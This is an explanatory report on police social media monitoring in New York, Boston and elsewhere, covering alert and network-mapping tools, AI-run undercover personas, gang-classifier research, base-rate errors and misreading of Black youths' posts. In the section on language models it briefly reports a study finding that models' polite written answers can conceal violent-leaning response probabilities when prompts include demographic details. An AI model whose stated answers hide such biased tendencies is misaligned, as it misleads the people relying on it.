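# Social media analytics in city policing: bias, surveillance and the labelling of vulnerable communities as criminal

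## How do police use social media analytics?

In policing, social media analytics means collecting and analysing posts, images and connections from platforms such as Facebook, Instagram and Snapchat to draw conclusions about people or places. Police do some of this by hand and some with software. They get the posts through social media monitoring, which is the continuous watching of accounts, keywords or areas. Officers use the results to find suspects, work out who knows whom, decide where to send patrols, and support entries in gang databases. A gang database, such as New York's Criminal Group Database, is a police list of people alleged to belong to gangs or crews. Police can usually add a name without a conviction.

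Some police use of social media causes little controversy. A public post that makes a specific threat is evidence like any other, and even the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University and a persistent critic of police monitoring, accepts that targeted use can be appropriate and productive. The dispute is mostly about broader monitoring, in which police watch people whom nobody suspects of a crime and draw conclusions from details such as a hat or a friendship.

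### From a post to a police record

A hypothetical teenager in Boston posts a photograph on a public Instagram account. It shows four friends on a street corner, one of them in a Chicago Bulls cap, and is tagged with the location. The police rules that follow are real and come from Boston and New York.

An officer can collect a picture from social media by opening the account that posted it. Software can collect posts in bulk, either through an application programming interface (API), a data feed that a platform offers to outside developers, or by scraping, where a program loads page after page and copies the contents. Platforms' terms of service generally forbid scraping.

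Police then filter posts, usually by words and places, because no force could read everything. New York's police department, the NYPD, buys alerts from the company Dataminr. Under the NYPD's policy on these alerts, *Media Aggregation Services* (2026), each officer chooses topics and locations. The service searches thousands of public sources and sends any match by email or to the officer's phone. An alert can include a link to the post, the time, the source and a location. The service does not access private messages or private accounts.

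At this point the police have a picture of someone but may know only a nickname. The Boston Police Department (2023) told the Brennan Center in written answers that its Youth Violence Strike Force goes "to great lengths" to identify unknown account holders who draw attention, mostly by interacting with known gang members or posing with a gun. Under the NYPD's *Social Network Analysis Tools* (2026), officers may download a public image and run it through the department's separate facial recognition system.

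An officer may then judge by eye what the picture means, or a classifier may do so. A classifier is a program that sorts items into categories such as "threat" and "no threat". Both officers and classifiers can make mistakes. A harmless person or post that is flagged is called a false positive.

Police also store what they find. In Boston, an officer whose online observations lead to a "significant encounter" or to criminal charges must write a report on Form 26. Officers who used an undercover account must record how they identified and "friended" the target, what they knew beforehand, what they saw and what they did about it. The strike force told the Brennan Center that it keeps no searchable database of social media intelligence beyond these reports. The NYPD puts relevant material into its case management systems. How long it stays there depends on how the case ends, and a case that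 leads to a prosecution stays open until the appeals have run out. The police copy remains even if the user deletes the original post, and the NYPD gives deletion by users as one of its reasons for having the software.

The Boston strike force has used clothing seen on social media to corroborate gang affiliation. The Brennan Center (2026) reports that police listed some people in the city's gang database simply for wearing Bulls apparel or certain brands of sneaker.

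Boston police officers file Form 26 only when they have an encounter to report, so an officer who watches a social media account for months and sees nothing of interest does not file one. Analysts at the Boston Regional Intelligence Center, which the police department runs, also need not formally document their continuing use of a false identity. As a result, nobody can use these records to work out how often police watched the wrong person.

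### Five ways of watching

Manual searching is the simplest method and, judging by police accounts, the one officers use routinely. Michael Gerber, an NYPD deputy commissioner, told New York's city council in February 2025 that detectives investigating a crew read the public posts of people involved in it, and that field intelligence officers do the same for gangs in their precinct (citymeetings.nyc, *NYPD's social media monitoring practices and policies*, 2025). Boston's strike force described "routine or periodic manual review" with the help of free tools such as Snap Map, which places public Snapchat posts on a map. Officers there can follow an account merely because it might lead to information about gang activity or because its owner associates with an active gang member, and the same criteria apply to people under 18.

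Police officers can use covert accounts under false names to see material that is hidden from strangers. New York's police sometimes do this, according to citymeetings.nyc's *NYPD's social media monitoring practices and safeguards for protected speech* (2025). In Boston, once an undercover account follows a few people who meet the criteria, the platform starts suggesting their friends. The Boston Police Department said that an officer needs no prior knowledge of a person to send a request to a "suggested add". The platform's friend-recommendation algorithm therefore influences whom the police watch.

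Keyword and location alerts let an officer choose words or an area and then see the accounts whose posts match. During the U.S. Open of Surfing in 2015, police in Huntington Beach, California, watched posts from around the local parking garages for words like "gun", "fight" and "shoot", and sent patrols to look into possible incidents. Data-Smart City Solutions' *Mining Social Media Data for Policing, the Ethical Way*, from Harvard, describes the exercise as relatively successful. Such alerts could also produce false positives, since surfers there talk of "shooting the pier" when they ride a wave between its pilings. The NYPD gives the similar example of setting alerts for words such as "bomb" and "explosive" in Times Square on New Year's Eve.

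Network mapping software analyzes the connections between accounts rather than the content of posts, using follows, tags, comments and similar interactions. The NYPD says that if several people commit an assault together, the tools can reveal ties between them that investigators did not know about. This is useful and hard to do by hand. But a link shows only that two accounts interacted, so a cousin or a classmate can look much the same as an accomplice. The technique is not new. Gizmodo reported on a 2014 email, from the files of Boston's intelligence center, about a "Target Tracker" that could show a person's affiliations across all social media.

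Automated scoring or summarising goes furthest, because the program gives police a verdict or a profile instead of a set of posts. Beware, a product its makers presented to a council member in Fresno, California, gave residents and properties a threat level of green, yellow or red based on social media posts. An older list of vendors in Law360's *LAPD Case Sheds Light On Agencies' Social Media Monitoring* includes Cobwebs, whose software analyses sentiment, and Skopenow, which offers "behavioral recognition" from images and text. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Stop the Chill* (2026), an advocacy piece, argues that newer systems are better at classifying posts as positive, negative or threatening.

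Police in New York and Boston say they routinely search social media manually and use covert accounts. Large forces commonly buy tools for alerts and network maps. The evidence on threat scoring comes mostly from vendors' descriptions. A police department's name on a client list proves that it bought the product, but not that its officers act on the scores. Neither of the NYPD's 2026 policies describes a threat score for a post or a person.

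### Geofeedia and the platforms

Geofeedia, the Chicago company that made this market famous, sold privileged access to social media data. In 2016 Matt Cagle, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Northern California, described what the group had found in records from Californian police. Instagram gave Geofeedia a stream of public posts, including any location data attached to them. Facebook supplied a feed, intended for media companies and brands, that ranked public posts on a chosen topic, hashtag or place. Twitter, through a subsidiary, let Geofeedia search its database of public tweets. Geofeedia claimed to have 500 law enforcement and public safety clients, and one of its representatives told police that a feature had, "with great success", covered the protests in Ferguson, Missouri, over the police killing of Michael Brown.

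Instagram and Facebook ended Geofeedia's access on 19 September 2016, after the ACLU took its findings to them. Twitter shut off Geofeedia's account when the ACLU went public on 11 October, as Fortune (2016) reported. In Government Technology's *ACLU Concerns Over Police Surveillance*, Facebook said that Geofeedia had only ever seen data that people chose to make public, but had used it for purposes beyond those Facebook allowed. That is probably a fair description of the feed, but it leaves out the fake profiles. According to Data-Smart City Solutions, Geofeedia and a competitor, SnapTrends, also used fake profiles, often with provocative pictures of women, to track users' locations whether or not those users tagged their posts.

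The platforms also cut off SnapTrends and another firm, Media Sonar, and in 2017 Facebook and Instagram, which Meta owns, banned the use of their back-end data for surveillance. These bans applied to the feeds, so an officer could still read public pages, and a vendor willing to break the terms of service could still scrape them. Dallas police, for example, have used Cobwebs, which builds dossiers by scraping. Voice Media Group's *Dallas Police to Renew Contract for Social Media Monitoring Banned by Meta* describes a plan to extend a three-year arrangement by another three years with the help of federal homeland security money.

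According to the ACLU of Massachusetts, Boston's intelligence center used the monitoring tool Geofeedia from 2014 to 2016, and the police commissioner then dropped plans to replace it after a public backlash. In February 2023 the police department said it paid for no monitoring software, but by the 2024 presidential election it had three such tools.

### How many forces do it, and what they buy now

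The most-quoted figures come from a 2016 survey by the International Association of Chiefs of Police and the Urban Institute, a research organisation. Data-Smart City Solutions reports that 76 percent of respondents said they looked for crime tips on social media, 72 percent gauged the public mood and 70 percent gathered intelligence. These categories are broad enough that a department could count itself in the first by posting an appeal for witnesses on Facebook, and the percentages don't distinguish officers who browse by hand from forces that pay for software. The ACLU's requests to 63 California agencies the same year give a better idea of software use. The Washington Times (2016) reported that of the 52 agencies that had answered, 21 (about 40 percent) used monitoring tools and 13 (25 percent) had used Geofeedia. These figures cover one state in the last months before the platforms closed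 the feeds.

Contracts and disclosure documents are a more current guide for 2025 and 2026, but each covers a single force, so they cannot yield a national percentage. The NYPD names ShadowDragon and Voyager Labs as the makers of its network analysis tools, and Dataminr as the maker of its alert tool. Using records that the Brennan Center obtained through a lawsuit, Accurso (2025) reported in *D.C. Police Continue Heavy Investment in Social Media Monitoring* that police in Washington, D.C., have spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on monitoring. For its guide to the companies involved, *Third-Party Vendors of Social Media Monitoring Tools for Law Enforcement Agencies*, the center also drew on requests to police in Los Angeles and Baltimore.

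In July 2025, Boston's police reported on three "Social Media Analysis Tools" to the City Council, which voted that month to block the software. Miller (2026) reported in *Councillor Culpepper raises alarm over new police surveillance tools* that the department kept using two products, Chorus and Site Feed, and in June 2026 added a third, LifeRaft, which councillors learned about only in September.

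British police also buy social media analytics software. *Social Media Monitoring Platform* (2026), a notice from the Police and Crime Commissioner for Surrey, covers a four-year contract, from October 2025, for software that searches public posts for key terms to predict the need for policing, particularly at events. Surrey's is a county force, not a big-city one, and the contract costs £146,000 before tax, or about £36,500 a year, which is within the range of a single constable's pay.

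It is hard to establish whether the tools in New York contain a language model, the kind of AI that reads and writes text. Drafts of both NYPD policies stated that the tools did not use artificial intelligence or machine learning. The department dropped that statement from the final versions of February 2026, explaining that public comments had pointed to a lack of standard definitions for those terms. That may well be true, but it leaves New Yorkers without an answer.

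### Undercover personas run by AI

The clearest example of a language model in covert online policing is Overwatch, made by the New York company Massive Blue. Overwatch writes the messages that an officer would have to type when using an older covert account. Criminal Legal News' *AI Honeypots* says the system first scans open social media and other channels for possible suspects, then adopts a persona to talk to them. The company's personas include a 14-year-old boy, escorts, a "college protestor" and a 25-year-old from Dearborn, Michigan, whose parents came from Yemen and who speaks a particular dialect of Arabic.

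Pinal County, Arizona, is the best-documented customer for an AI tool that runs undercover online personas for police. According to Liberty Nation, which drew on reporting in Wired, the county signed a $360,000 contract for round-the-clock monitoring and up to 50 personas, and the state paid with an anti-human-trafficking grant. 404 Media's *This 'College Protester' Isn't Real. It's an AI-Powered Undercover Bot for Cops*, which draws on public records, reports that the technology had led to no known arrests by the summer of 2024. A company was still offering such personas to departments across the United States in August 2026, according to KUAR's radio item *AI online personas for cops spark First Amendment issues*.

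Police also use AI in a more limited way that is easy to confuse with this. *Conn. Police Use AI to Appear Younger in Online Predator Investigations* (2026) reports that undercover officers in Connecticut use age-regression software to look like minors when they investigate online predators. The software changes the officer's face, but the officer still does the talking.

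## Can software predict crime, or pick out gang members, from posts?

Most of the monitoring tools that police buy search posts or map connections. Researchers have gone further, using tweets to forecast where crimes will happen and training software to identify gang members from their accounts. Adding tweets made the crime forecasts slightly more accurate, at least for common crimes. Identifying gang members is much harder to defend, and better software only partly helps, because gang members are such a small share of any city that even a fairly accurate program will mostly flag people who don't belong to a gang.

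### Adding tweets to crime maps

Police usually draw crime maps from past crimes. In a method called kernel density estimation, an analyst plots last month's burglaries, for example, and spreads each one into a small smooth hill. Where burglaries cluster, the hills add up to higher ground. The method works reasonably well because crimes often happen near earlier crimes.

In *Predicting crime using Twitter and kernel density estimation* (2014), Matthew Gerber, an engineer at the University of Virginia, tested whether tweets could improve such a map. He combined 60,876 crimes from Chicago police records for the first three months of 2013 with about 1.5 million tweets from the same period that carried GPS coordinates inside the city.

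Gerber divided Chicago into squares one kilometre on a side and pooled a month of tweets from each square into a single document. A topic model, which is a program that finds groups of words that tend to occur together, then estimated how much of each document belonged to each topic. Around O'Hare airport the strongest topic contained words like "flight", "gate" and "delayed", and had a weight of 0.34. Gerber put these weights into a logistic regression together with the density of past crime:

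Probability of a crime at a point = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁ × past crime density + b₂ × topic 1 + b₃ × topic 2 + …))

The b's are numbers that the program fits to the data. For each type of crime, Gerber fitted the model on about a month of data, predicted the next day, moved forward a day and repeated. He scored a map by ranking small patches of the city from most to least threatened and measuring how quickly the actual crimes turned up as police went down the list. A score of 0.5 is no better than picking patches at random, and higher is better. These are some of the results for March 2013:

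| Crime type | Crimes in the test | Score from past crimes only | Score with tweets added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | 4,776 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Battery | 4,355 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Criminal damage | 2,255 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Robbery | 763 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Arson | 33 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Kidnapping | 19 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Homicide | 16 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Gambling | 13 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Stalking | 11 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
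| Intimidation | 9 | 0.66 | 0.48 |

Adding tweets improved the prediction score for 19 of the 25 crime types. People usually cite this figure, but it gives stalking the same weight as theft. Stalking had the largest gain, but it had only 11 cases and started from a score worse than chance. The large losses for intimidation and kidnapping are based on similarly few cases. The results for common crimes are more reliable, and most of those gains were between 0.01 and 0.05.

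The amount of ground police must watch to get the gain also matters, because they can patrol only a small part of a city. For drug offences, the map's largest improvement came when police watched the most threatened 11 percent of Chicago, where it captured 7 percentage points more of the crimes. The largest improvement for theft was the same size, but police had to watch 30 percent of the city to get it, which is too much to be practical.

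It's also unclear what the tweets contributed. One topic that strongly raised the forecast for criminal damage contained the words "united", "center", "blackhawks" and "bulls", which refer to a Chicago sports arena and the teams that play there. Talk of the aquarium and the planetarium lowered the forecast for theft. The model seems to have learned what kind of place each square was, and a list of stadiums and museums might have provided some of the same information. Gerber did not test that. He accepts that his method cannot establish a causal connection between tweets and crimes, according to Police Professional's *Using social media to predict crimes*.

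Later studies found similar gains. *Deep Multi-view Spatio-Temporal Network for Urban Crime Prediction* (2021) combined tweets with weather data, again in Chicago, and reported improvements for 19 of 22 crime types, the largest being 6.7 percent. In New York, *Improving Crime Count Forecasts Using Twitter and Taxi Data* (2020) found better forecasts for some crimes. *Inequality, Crime and Public Health* (2022), a survey of the field, notes that other studies of Twitter data were less encouraging. It also describes researchers who use tweets to estimate how many people are in an area at a given time. That may explain part of the benefit, since busy places have more potential victims.

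### Where the link broke down in London

Williams, Burnap and Sloan (2016), in *Crime Sensing with Big Data*, thought Gerber's topics were close to meaningless. Their example was a topic linked to prostitution that included the words "studios", "continental", "village" and "Ukrainian". They preferred to start from a theory, and chose "broken windows", which holds that visible neglect, such as litter and graffiti, leads to crime. They therefore counted tweets that complained about neglect. They took candidate phrases from interviews with residents and had 700 online workers judge whether the phrases described neighbourhood decay. Then they compared 8.4 million tweets with police crime records, month by month, for 28 London boroughs between August 2013 and August 2014.

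Adding the tweets raised the share of variation that the model explained for all nine crime types, from 48 to 67 percent for household burglary and from 50 to 71 percent for violence. These gains look far better than Chicago's, but the London model was easier to improve because it started from census figures, such as unemployment and the share of young people, and contained no crime history. Census figures stay the same all year, so they cannot explain why a borough has more burglaries in one month than another, and many other kinds of monthly data might also have improved the model. The study therefore doesn't show what tweets would add to an ordinary police crime map. It also didn't forecast crime, because the tweets and the crimes came from the same month.

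When the researchers separated low-crime boroughs from high-crime ones, they found that in low-crime boroughs, more tweets complaining about neglect went with more violence, criminal damage, drug possession and theft from vehicles. In high-crime boroughs the link mostly disappeared, and for burglary and vehicle theft it reversed, with fewer complaints where there was more crime. Williams and colleagues suggest that people in high-crime areas may no longer bother to tweet about graffiti, and that residents of low-crime areas may report the same incident both on Twitter and to the police. In either case, police who relied on these tweets would get better information about low-crime boroughs than about high-crime ones, where they need it more.

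Some vendors began using social media to predict crime before it was clear whether this worked. Mic's *Police Are Sweeping Up Tweets and Friending You on Facebook* (2015) reported that Hitachi's crime-mapping software searched geotagged tweets for terms associated with higher crime, including local slang in areas with known gang activity. PredPol, a popular competitor, refused to use social media. Its chief executive, Larry Samuels, said the evidence wasn't good enough to justify it.

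There is little evidence about what happened when police used such systems. Borradaile and Burkhardt (2020), in *Whose Tweets are Surveilled for the Police*, wrote that nobody had yet studied how social media affected decisions in predictive policing. They obtained logs from the police in Corvallis, Oregon, who used a monitoring tool called DigitalStakeout. The tool searched for drug crime using a list of keywords that included "snow", "high", "hop" and "broken". According to the logs, the Corvallis police never opened the results of the automated searches.

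### Training software to recognise a gang member

By 2015 some police were more interested in predictions about people than about places. Jonathan Lewin, the Chicago police department's chief technology officer, told Mic that he was "less excited by geographic prediction" and that "subject-based prediction" was the next big thing. An error in subject-based prediction can put a person's name in a file, rather than just sending a patrol to the wrong street.

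Balasuriya, Wijeratne and colleagues (2016), in *Finding Street Gang Members on Twitter*, built a classifier to pick out gang members, partly with money from the US Department of Justice. To find examples to train it on, they searched Twitter profiles for hashtags that mourned dead friends, called for friends' release from jail or expressed hatred of the police. They also looked at the accounts of murdered rappers and of some people followed or retweeted by accounts already in the sample.

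The researchers then decided by eye who was a gang member. They looked for guns, stacks of cash, hand signs, threatening slang, and messages of support for prisoners or the recently dead. If an account's pictures, words and tweets all suggested a gang, they labelled its owner a member, which gave them 400 "gang" accounts. Of the 2,865 comparison accounts, 2,000 came from a random sample of American users and 865 belonged to people who used similar hashtags but whom the researchers judged not to be members.

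So the classifier learned to reproduce the researchers' impressions of profiles. The paper doesn't describe checking the ordinary accounts against convictions, police files or interviews. Balasuriya and colleagues admit that the labelling was partly subjective, though they believe that "any reasonable analyst" would have agreed with them. That may be true of the most blatant profiles. But they also found that relatives of gang members posted the same hashtags, and that most of the people they reached through follows and retweets were not members. The paper lists "women" as a separate category of these non-members.

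The classifier used counts of words and emojis, automatic descriptions of profile pictures, and text from the YouTube videos that people shared. Some differences were large; for instance, 53 percent of the "gang" accounts had used the pistol emoji together with the "100" emoji, against 1.7 percent of the others. The researchers removed their original search terms before training but left in the slang and picture descriptions, so the classifier learned from much the same material they had used to decide which accounts belonged to gang members. A high score could therefore mean that the program identified gang members accurately, or only that it reproduced the researchers' judgments.

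The team tested the program by repeatedly training it on nine-tenths of the accounts and trying it on the rest. The best version that could handle every account caught 64 percent of the "gang" accounts and wrongly flagged about 1.2 percent of the others. Eighty-eight percent of its flags were correct.

That figure depends heavily on who was in the test. "Gang" accounts made up 12 percent of the test accounts, but they would be much rarer in a city. By the paper's count, the United States has over 1.23 million gang members, roughly 0.4 percent of the population. If the same program, with the same error rates, searched 100,000 accounts of which 1 percent belonged to gang members, it would flag about 640 people correctly and 1,180 wrongly, and its precision would fall from 88 to 35 percent. The real figure could be better, since almost a third of the non-members in the test were lookalikes,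 who are harder to tell apart from members. It could easily be worse in a neighbourhood where half the teenagers share the slang and the music.

The researchers also tried the program on 24,162 new accounts from Los Angeles and ten neighbourhoods on Chicago's South Side. There were too many accounts to label, so they looked only at those the program had flagged. Many had hand signs, weapons or gang names. Others used the same emojis and curse words as the "gang" accounts but showed no other sign of a gang. Without labels, nobody could calculate the program's precision or how many gang members it had missed.

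### Labelling a crime as gang-related

Seo, Chan and colleagues (2018), in *Partially Generative Neural Networks for Gang Crime Classification with Partial Information*, tried to classify crimes instead of people. They used Los Angeles police records, not social media posts, but the problems are much the same. Their program classified homicides, robberies and serious assaults as gang-related or not, based on the weapon, the number of suspects, the type of location, the gang territory and an officer's written account of the crime.

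That written account takes time to produce, so the researchers designed the program to work without it. They turned each account into a list of 300 numbers that roughly represented its wording. During training, part of the program learned to generate such a list from the other four facts. When an account was missing, the program used the generated numbers instead. These numbers only estimate what an officer would typically write about a crime with that weapon in that place, so they add no new information about the crime itself.

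Here the labels that gang officers had given the crimes were used as the correct answers. Police may call a crime gang-related if there is any evidence that a suspect or victim is a gang member, or if the crime is merely consistent with gang activity. One sign of gang activity is a location in or near gang territory, which the program also used as an input. A program trained this way can learn how officers label crimes without anyone finding out whether the labels are correct.

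The program scored about 0.92 with the written account and between 0.84 and 0.86 without it. The score is the chance that the program ranks a randomly chosen gang crime above a randomly chosen other crime, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The researchers used equal numbers of gang crimes and other crimes for each test, although gang crimes made up only about 17 percent of serious assaults and 12 to 13 percent of robberies in the real records.

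The ranking score shouldn't change much with the mix of crimes, so a police chief can't tell from it how many flags will be right. Suppose a program catches 80 percent of gang crimes and wrongly flags 20 percent of other crimes. In a test where half the crimes are gang crimes, 80 percent of its flags are correct. Among 1,000 robberies of which 120 are gang-related, it would flag 96 correctly and 176 wrongly, so only 35 percent would be correct.

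### What language models change

These older programs counted words and emojis, or averaged the words of a report, while a modern language model can interpret a sentence in context. In *Large language models can disambiguate opioid slang on social media* (2026), all four models tested could separate posts about opioids from posts that used the same slang for something else. Their main advantage was finding more of the relevant posts. The researchers suggest that the approach would work for other rare topics, and there is little reason to think gang slang would be an exception.

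But finding posts about opioids is easier than finding people who take them. The opioid researchers say that no text analysis can accurately determine whether someone uses opioids, because anything a person posts may be false. Likewise, when a teenager boasts online of belonging to a gang, even a reader who understands the post well can't tell whether the claim is true.

Recent work on policing has mostly addressed related tasks. *Large Language Models for Detection of Life-Threatening Texts* (2025) used the open models Gemma, Mistral and Llama-2 to find language that suggests harm to oneself or others, and named alerts to police as one possible use. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) applied language models to three months of incident logs from one unit of a British police force, to find people who might need help. It notes that few studies have tested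 how well such models analyse criminal justice material.

Language models have also been tested on crime prediction. According to the survey *Urban Computing in the Era of Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-4 sometimes predicted crime better without special training than older methods trained for the task. *CrimeMind* (2025) simulates where crime occurs in a city, using agents that run on language models. Neither result shows that software can identify offenders from their posts.

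A language model's fluent answers can also hide bias. *Uncovering Hidden Violent Tendencies in LLMs* (2025) gave models morally ambiguous scenarios and compared their written answers with the probabilities they assigned to different responses. The written answers stayed polite and nonviolent, but the probabilities could favour other responses, particularly when the prompt included demographic details.

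### Why most flags would be wrong

The arithmetic of rare traits applies to any classifier, old or new. The share of a population that really has the trait is the base rate, and precision depends on it as follows:

Precision = (catch rate × base rate) / (catch rate × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

Suppose 1 percent of 100,000 accounts belong to gang members, and a classifier catches 80 percent of the members but wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else. It would flag 800 of the 1,000 members and 4,950 of the 99,000 non-members. Only about 14 percent of those 5,750 flags would be correct, because non-members far outnumber members.

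This classifier labels 94,850 of the 100,000 accounts correctly, so a vendor could truthfully advertise it as 95 percent accurate, even though a program that never flagged anyone would be 99 percent accurate.

Predicting violence is even harder. If 0.1 percent of the account holders, or 100 people, will commit a particular violent act, the same classifier correctly flags 80 of them and wrongly flags 4,995 others. Its precision is about 1.6 percent, which means it wrongly flags roughly 62 people for each person it correctly identifies.

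A better program would help only if it were much better. If it caught 80 percent of gang members, it could wrongly flag only about 0.8 percent of non-members for half the people it flagged to be gang members. For the violent act, the limit would be 0.08 percent, or about one mistake in every 1,250 people.

These errors may affect some groups more than others. Suppose the 100,000 accounts are split equally between Groups A and B, which have the same share of gang members, but the classifier wrongly flags twice as many accounts in Group B. This could happen if Group B uses slang or a dialect that the software processes poorly.

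| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Gang members | 500 | 500 |
| False positive rate | 5 percent | 10 percent |
| Members flagged | 400 | 400 |
| Non-members flagged | 2,475 | 4,950 |
| Precision | 13.9 percent | 7.5 percent |

Group B has no more gang members than Group A, but it contains two-thirds of the people wrongly flagged. An innocent person in Group B has a one-in-ten chance of being flagged, compared with one in twenty in Group A. A police commander who saw only the totals, 5,350 flags in Group B and 2,875 in Group A, might conclude that Group B had the bigger gang problem. If officers then watched Group B more closely, the records they produced could seem to confirm that conclusion.

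### Can human review fix this?

Defenders of these tools reply that a flag is only a lead, which a person will check before anyone acts on it. Balasuriya and colleagues think flags from their own classifier need further investigation and extensive evidence from other sources. Doug Haubert, the city prosecutor of Long Beach, California, saw a use for such leads. He said in a news report reposted by The Living Library that software like that of Seo and colleagues could change how police respond to a crime before they have fully investigated it.

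This reply is reasonable up to a point. Detectives follow weak leads all the time, and they rarely search a whole city. They usually start with people they already connect to a crew. Suppose they check 1,000 such accounts and 200 belong to gang members. The classifier from the example above would flag 160 members and 40 others, so 80 percent of its flags would be correct. But the others in this pool are cousins, classmates and neighbours, who may use the same slang and mourn the same dead friends. If the false positive rate among them is 20 percent instead of 5, only half of the flags would be correct. The officers would also have done much of the work of identifying gang members themselves, by choosing whom to check.

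In a search of the whole city, the reviewers would have to check all 5,750 flagged accounts, which would take 2,875 hours at half an hour each. For the final list to be 90 percent correct and still include all 800 members, they could wrongly keep no more than 89 of the 4,950 innocent people, or fewer than 2 percent. They would have to be this accurate on the same accounts that the software had misclassified.

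To review a flagged account properly, officers would need evidence from outside the profile, such as a witness or a connection to a particular crime. An officer who only opens the profile sees the photographs and slang that triggered the flag. A classifier like the one from 2016 was trained on the judgments of people who assessed profiles the same way, so the officer will probably repeat many of its mistakes. But collecting outside evidence would mean investigating about six innocent people for every gang member, which is itself a considerable intrusion.

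Police would also have to delete the flags that reviewers rejected. To tell whether the review works, they would need to record how often reviewers rejected a flag and check a sample of unflagged accounts to see whom the software had missed.

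## Why are posts from poor city neighbourhoods misread as threats?

People and programs misread these posts mainly because they lack context or struggle with the language. An officer may understand every word of an apparent threat but not realise that it's a song lyric. A program trained mostly on standard English may misinterpret the words themselves when a post is in African American English, a rule-governed variety that many Black Americans speak. Both problems can affect the same post, but they need different remedies. Even software that handled the dialect perfectly would still lack local context, such as who had recently died in the neighbourhood.

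### Acting tough for several audiences

Forrest Stuart, a sociologist at Stanford University, spent two years studying 60 young men from five gang factions on Chicago's South Side. He recruited them through an after-school violence prevention programme that he directed. According to Stanford News' *Gang-associated youth avoid violence by acting tough online, Stanford sociologist finds* (2019), he observed them for 20 to 50 hours a week and interviewed them about what they had meant by the day's posts. He could therefore compare what they posted with what they did, which an officer who sees only the posts usually can't do.

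One of the men, whom Stuart calls Tevin, posted pictures of himself with a large pistol over a week. He had borrowed the gun and told Stuart he planned only to pose with it. By spreading out the pictures, he could seem armed for longer than he was, and perhaps walk home more safely. An officer could reasonably worry about the pictures, since even a borrowed gun can be fired, but they were poor evidence that Tevin meant to shoot anyone.

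Another man, Junior, got a longer probation because of aggressive posts aimed at a rival gang. He told Stuart that he wrote them to deter attacks that might spoil his attempt to "get right". If that's true, the court misread posts meant to prevent violence as a sign of violence.

Some young men also present themselves as violent online to make money. *Ballad of the Bullet* (Stuart, 2020) describes how makers of drill, a violent style of rap that began in Chicago, compete online to seem the most genuinely dangerous. An audience can bring them cash, invitations and even somewhere to sleep. A fan in Los Angeles sent one homeless 18-year-old $800 and a return air ticket so that they could make music videos together. Some men known worldwide as murderous drug lords lived in neighbourhoods where nobody could make a living from selling drugs any more.

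Stuart acknowledges that the posts aren't all performance. The same 18-year-old had until recently been one of the most feared robbers in his neighbourhood, and some online disputes continued in the street. In *Code of the Tweet* (2019), Stuart describes three kinds of online challenge that differ in how likely they are to lead to violence. In "cross referencing", a challenger digs up an old photograph that contradicts a rival's tough image. In "calling bluffs", he dares the rival to attempt a drive-by shooting and then publicises the refusal. In "catching lacking", he films himself confronting the rival at school, at work or on an errand with family, and sometimes injures him.

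Catching lacking was the most likely to lead to violence, and a video of it may already show an assault. Police who assumed that all online aggression was empty would be wrong about these videos.

Stuart told Stanford News that the majority of online challenges don't lead to violence offline. "Majority" could mean 51 percent or 99 percent, and the difference would matter a great deal to an officer deciding whether to act on a challenge. The young men studied came from a violence prevention programme in one part of one city, so the proportion could differ elsewhere.

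Jeffrey Lane, a sociologist now at Rutgers University, studied teenagers in central Harlem from 2009, while working for about three years as an outreach worker with a local pastor. Walters and Truong (2020), in *Digital Urban Ethnography*, describe how he followed the teenagers online, took screenshots of their posts and asked about them in person. Some of the teenagers also let him read their private messages.

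Lane found that young people kept their different audiences apart. In 2010 they avoided picking fights on Facebook, because their families used it, and behaved differently on Twitter. The Nation's *How Social-Media Surveillance of Teenagers Led to a New Kind of Policing* gives the example of "Sarah", a college student whose fight with another girl was shown in two online videos. She flagged the one on Facebook because it might hurt her career, but left the one on YouTube up, where it was harder to search for, because it helped her standing with her friends.

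This works only while the audiences stay separate. When parents, rivals, employers and police can all see the same post, a message written for one audience reaches others, who take it differently. Sociologists call this context collapse. Stuart (2024) contrasts it with life on the street, where young men could act one way in front of rivals and another way "back stage".

Police mostly see what teenagers say and do in public. A boy called JayVon acted tough with a girl in the street, but admitted in a private message that he wasn't quite the "thugman" she called him. Teenagers in the same group congratulated each other on their grades, which an officer with an alert for the word "gun" would never notice. People can misread even a click. In one indictment, prosecutors used a boy's "likes" on social media to characterise him as a gang member from 129th Street.

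Most of Lane's fieldwork dates from 2009 to 2012, when some teenagers still used Myspace. The Nation points out that young people have since moved towards platforms built around private messages. Police therefore probably see even less of the conversation, unless they use covert accounts.

### How local knowledge changes a post

Desmond Patton, a social work researcher, led a group at Columbia University that studied tweets by young people in Chicago who had gang ties. In *Artificial Intelligence and Inclusion* (2018), Frey, Patton and colleagues describe hiring two young men who had left gangs to explain what the tweets meant.

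In one tweet, the writer claims to be "Jay Smokin" and to be "thinkin bout DMoney". A stranger would probably think this was about marijuana and a friend. The young men explained that Jay was a rival gang member whom the writer had allegedly killed. Naming marijuana after a dead rival is a way to insult his gang and boast about his death. DMoney was the writer's friend, whom Chicago police had shot dead, so the tweet also expressed grief.

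Here, local knowledge made the tweet more alarming, but it didn't establish that the writer had killed Jay, because the young men who explained the boast couldn't confirm that it was true. Given Stuart's findings about borrowed guns and invented reputations, a detective would need other evidence.

Local knowledge can also show that a tweet is harmless. In another example, the writer denied killing someone's friend and said he didn't know the person. This looked like a reference to a real murder, and an outsider might well have started looking for the victim. The young men recognised it as lyrics by the Chicago rapper Lil Durk. Frey and colleagues say that song lyrics came up repeatedly in the tweets, and that they would have wrongly labelled many of them as aggressive without the young men's help.

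The two young men sometimes disagreed because they had lived different lives in different neighbourhoods. Frey and colleagues concluded that a post may not have a single correct meaning. This complicates training a classifier, which needs one label for each example.

### What local experts noticed

The group sorted tweets into three categories. "Loss" covered grief, sadness, loneliness and mentions of death or imprisonment. "Aggression" covered threats, but also insults, bragging, being constantly on guard and challenges to authority. "Other" covered everything else. A tweet labelled "aggression" in this research is therefore not necessarily a threat, and police who used the label as a threat warning would be misusing it.

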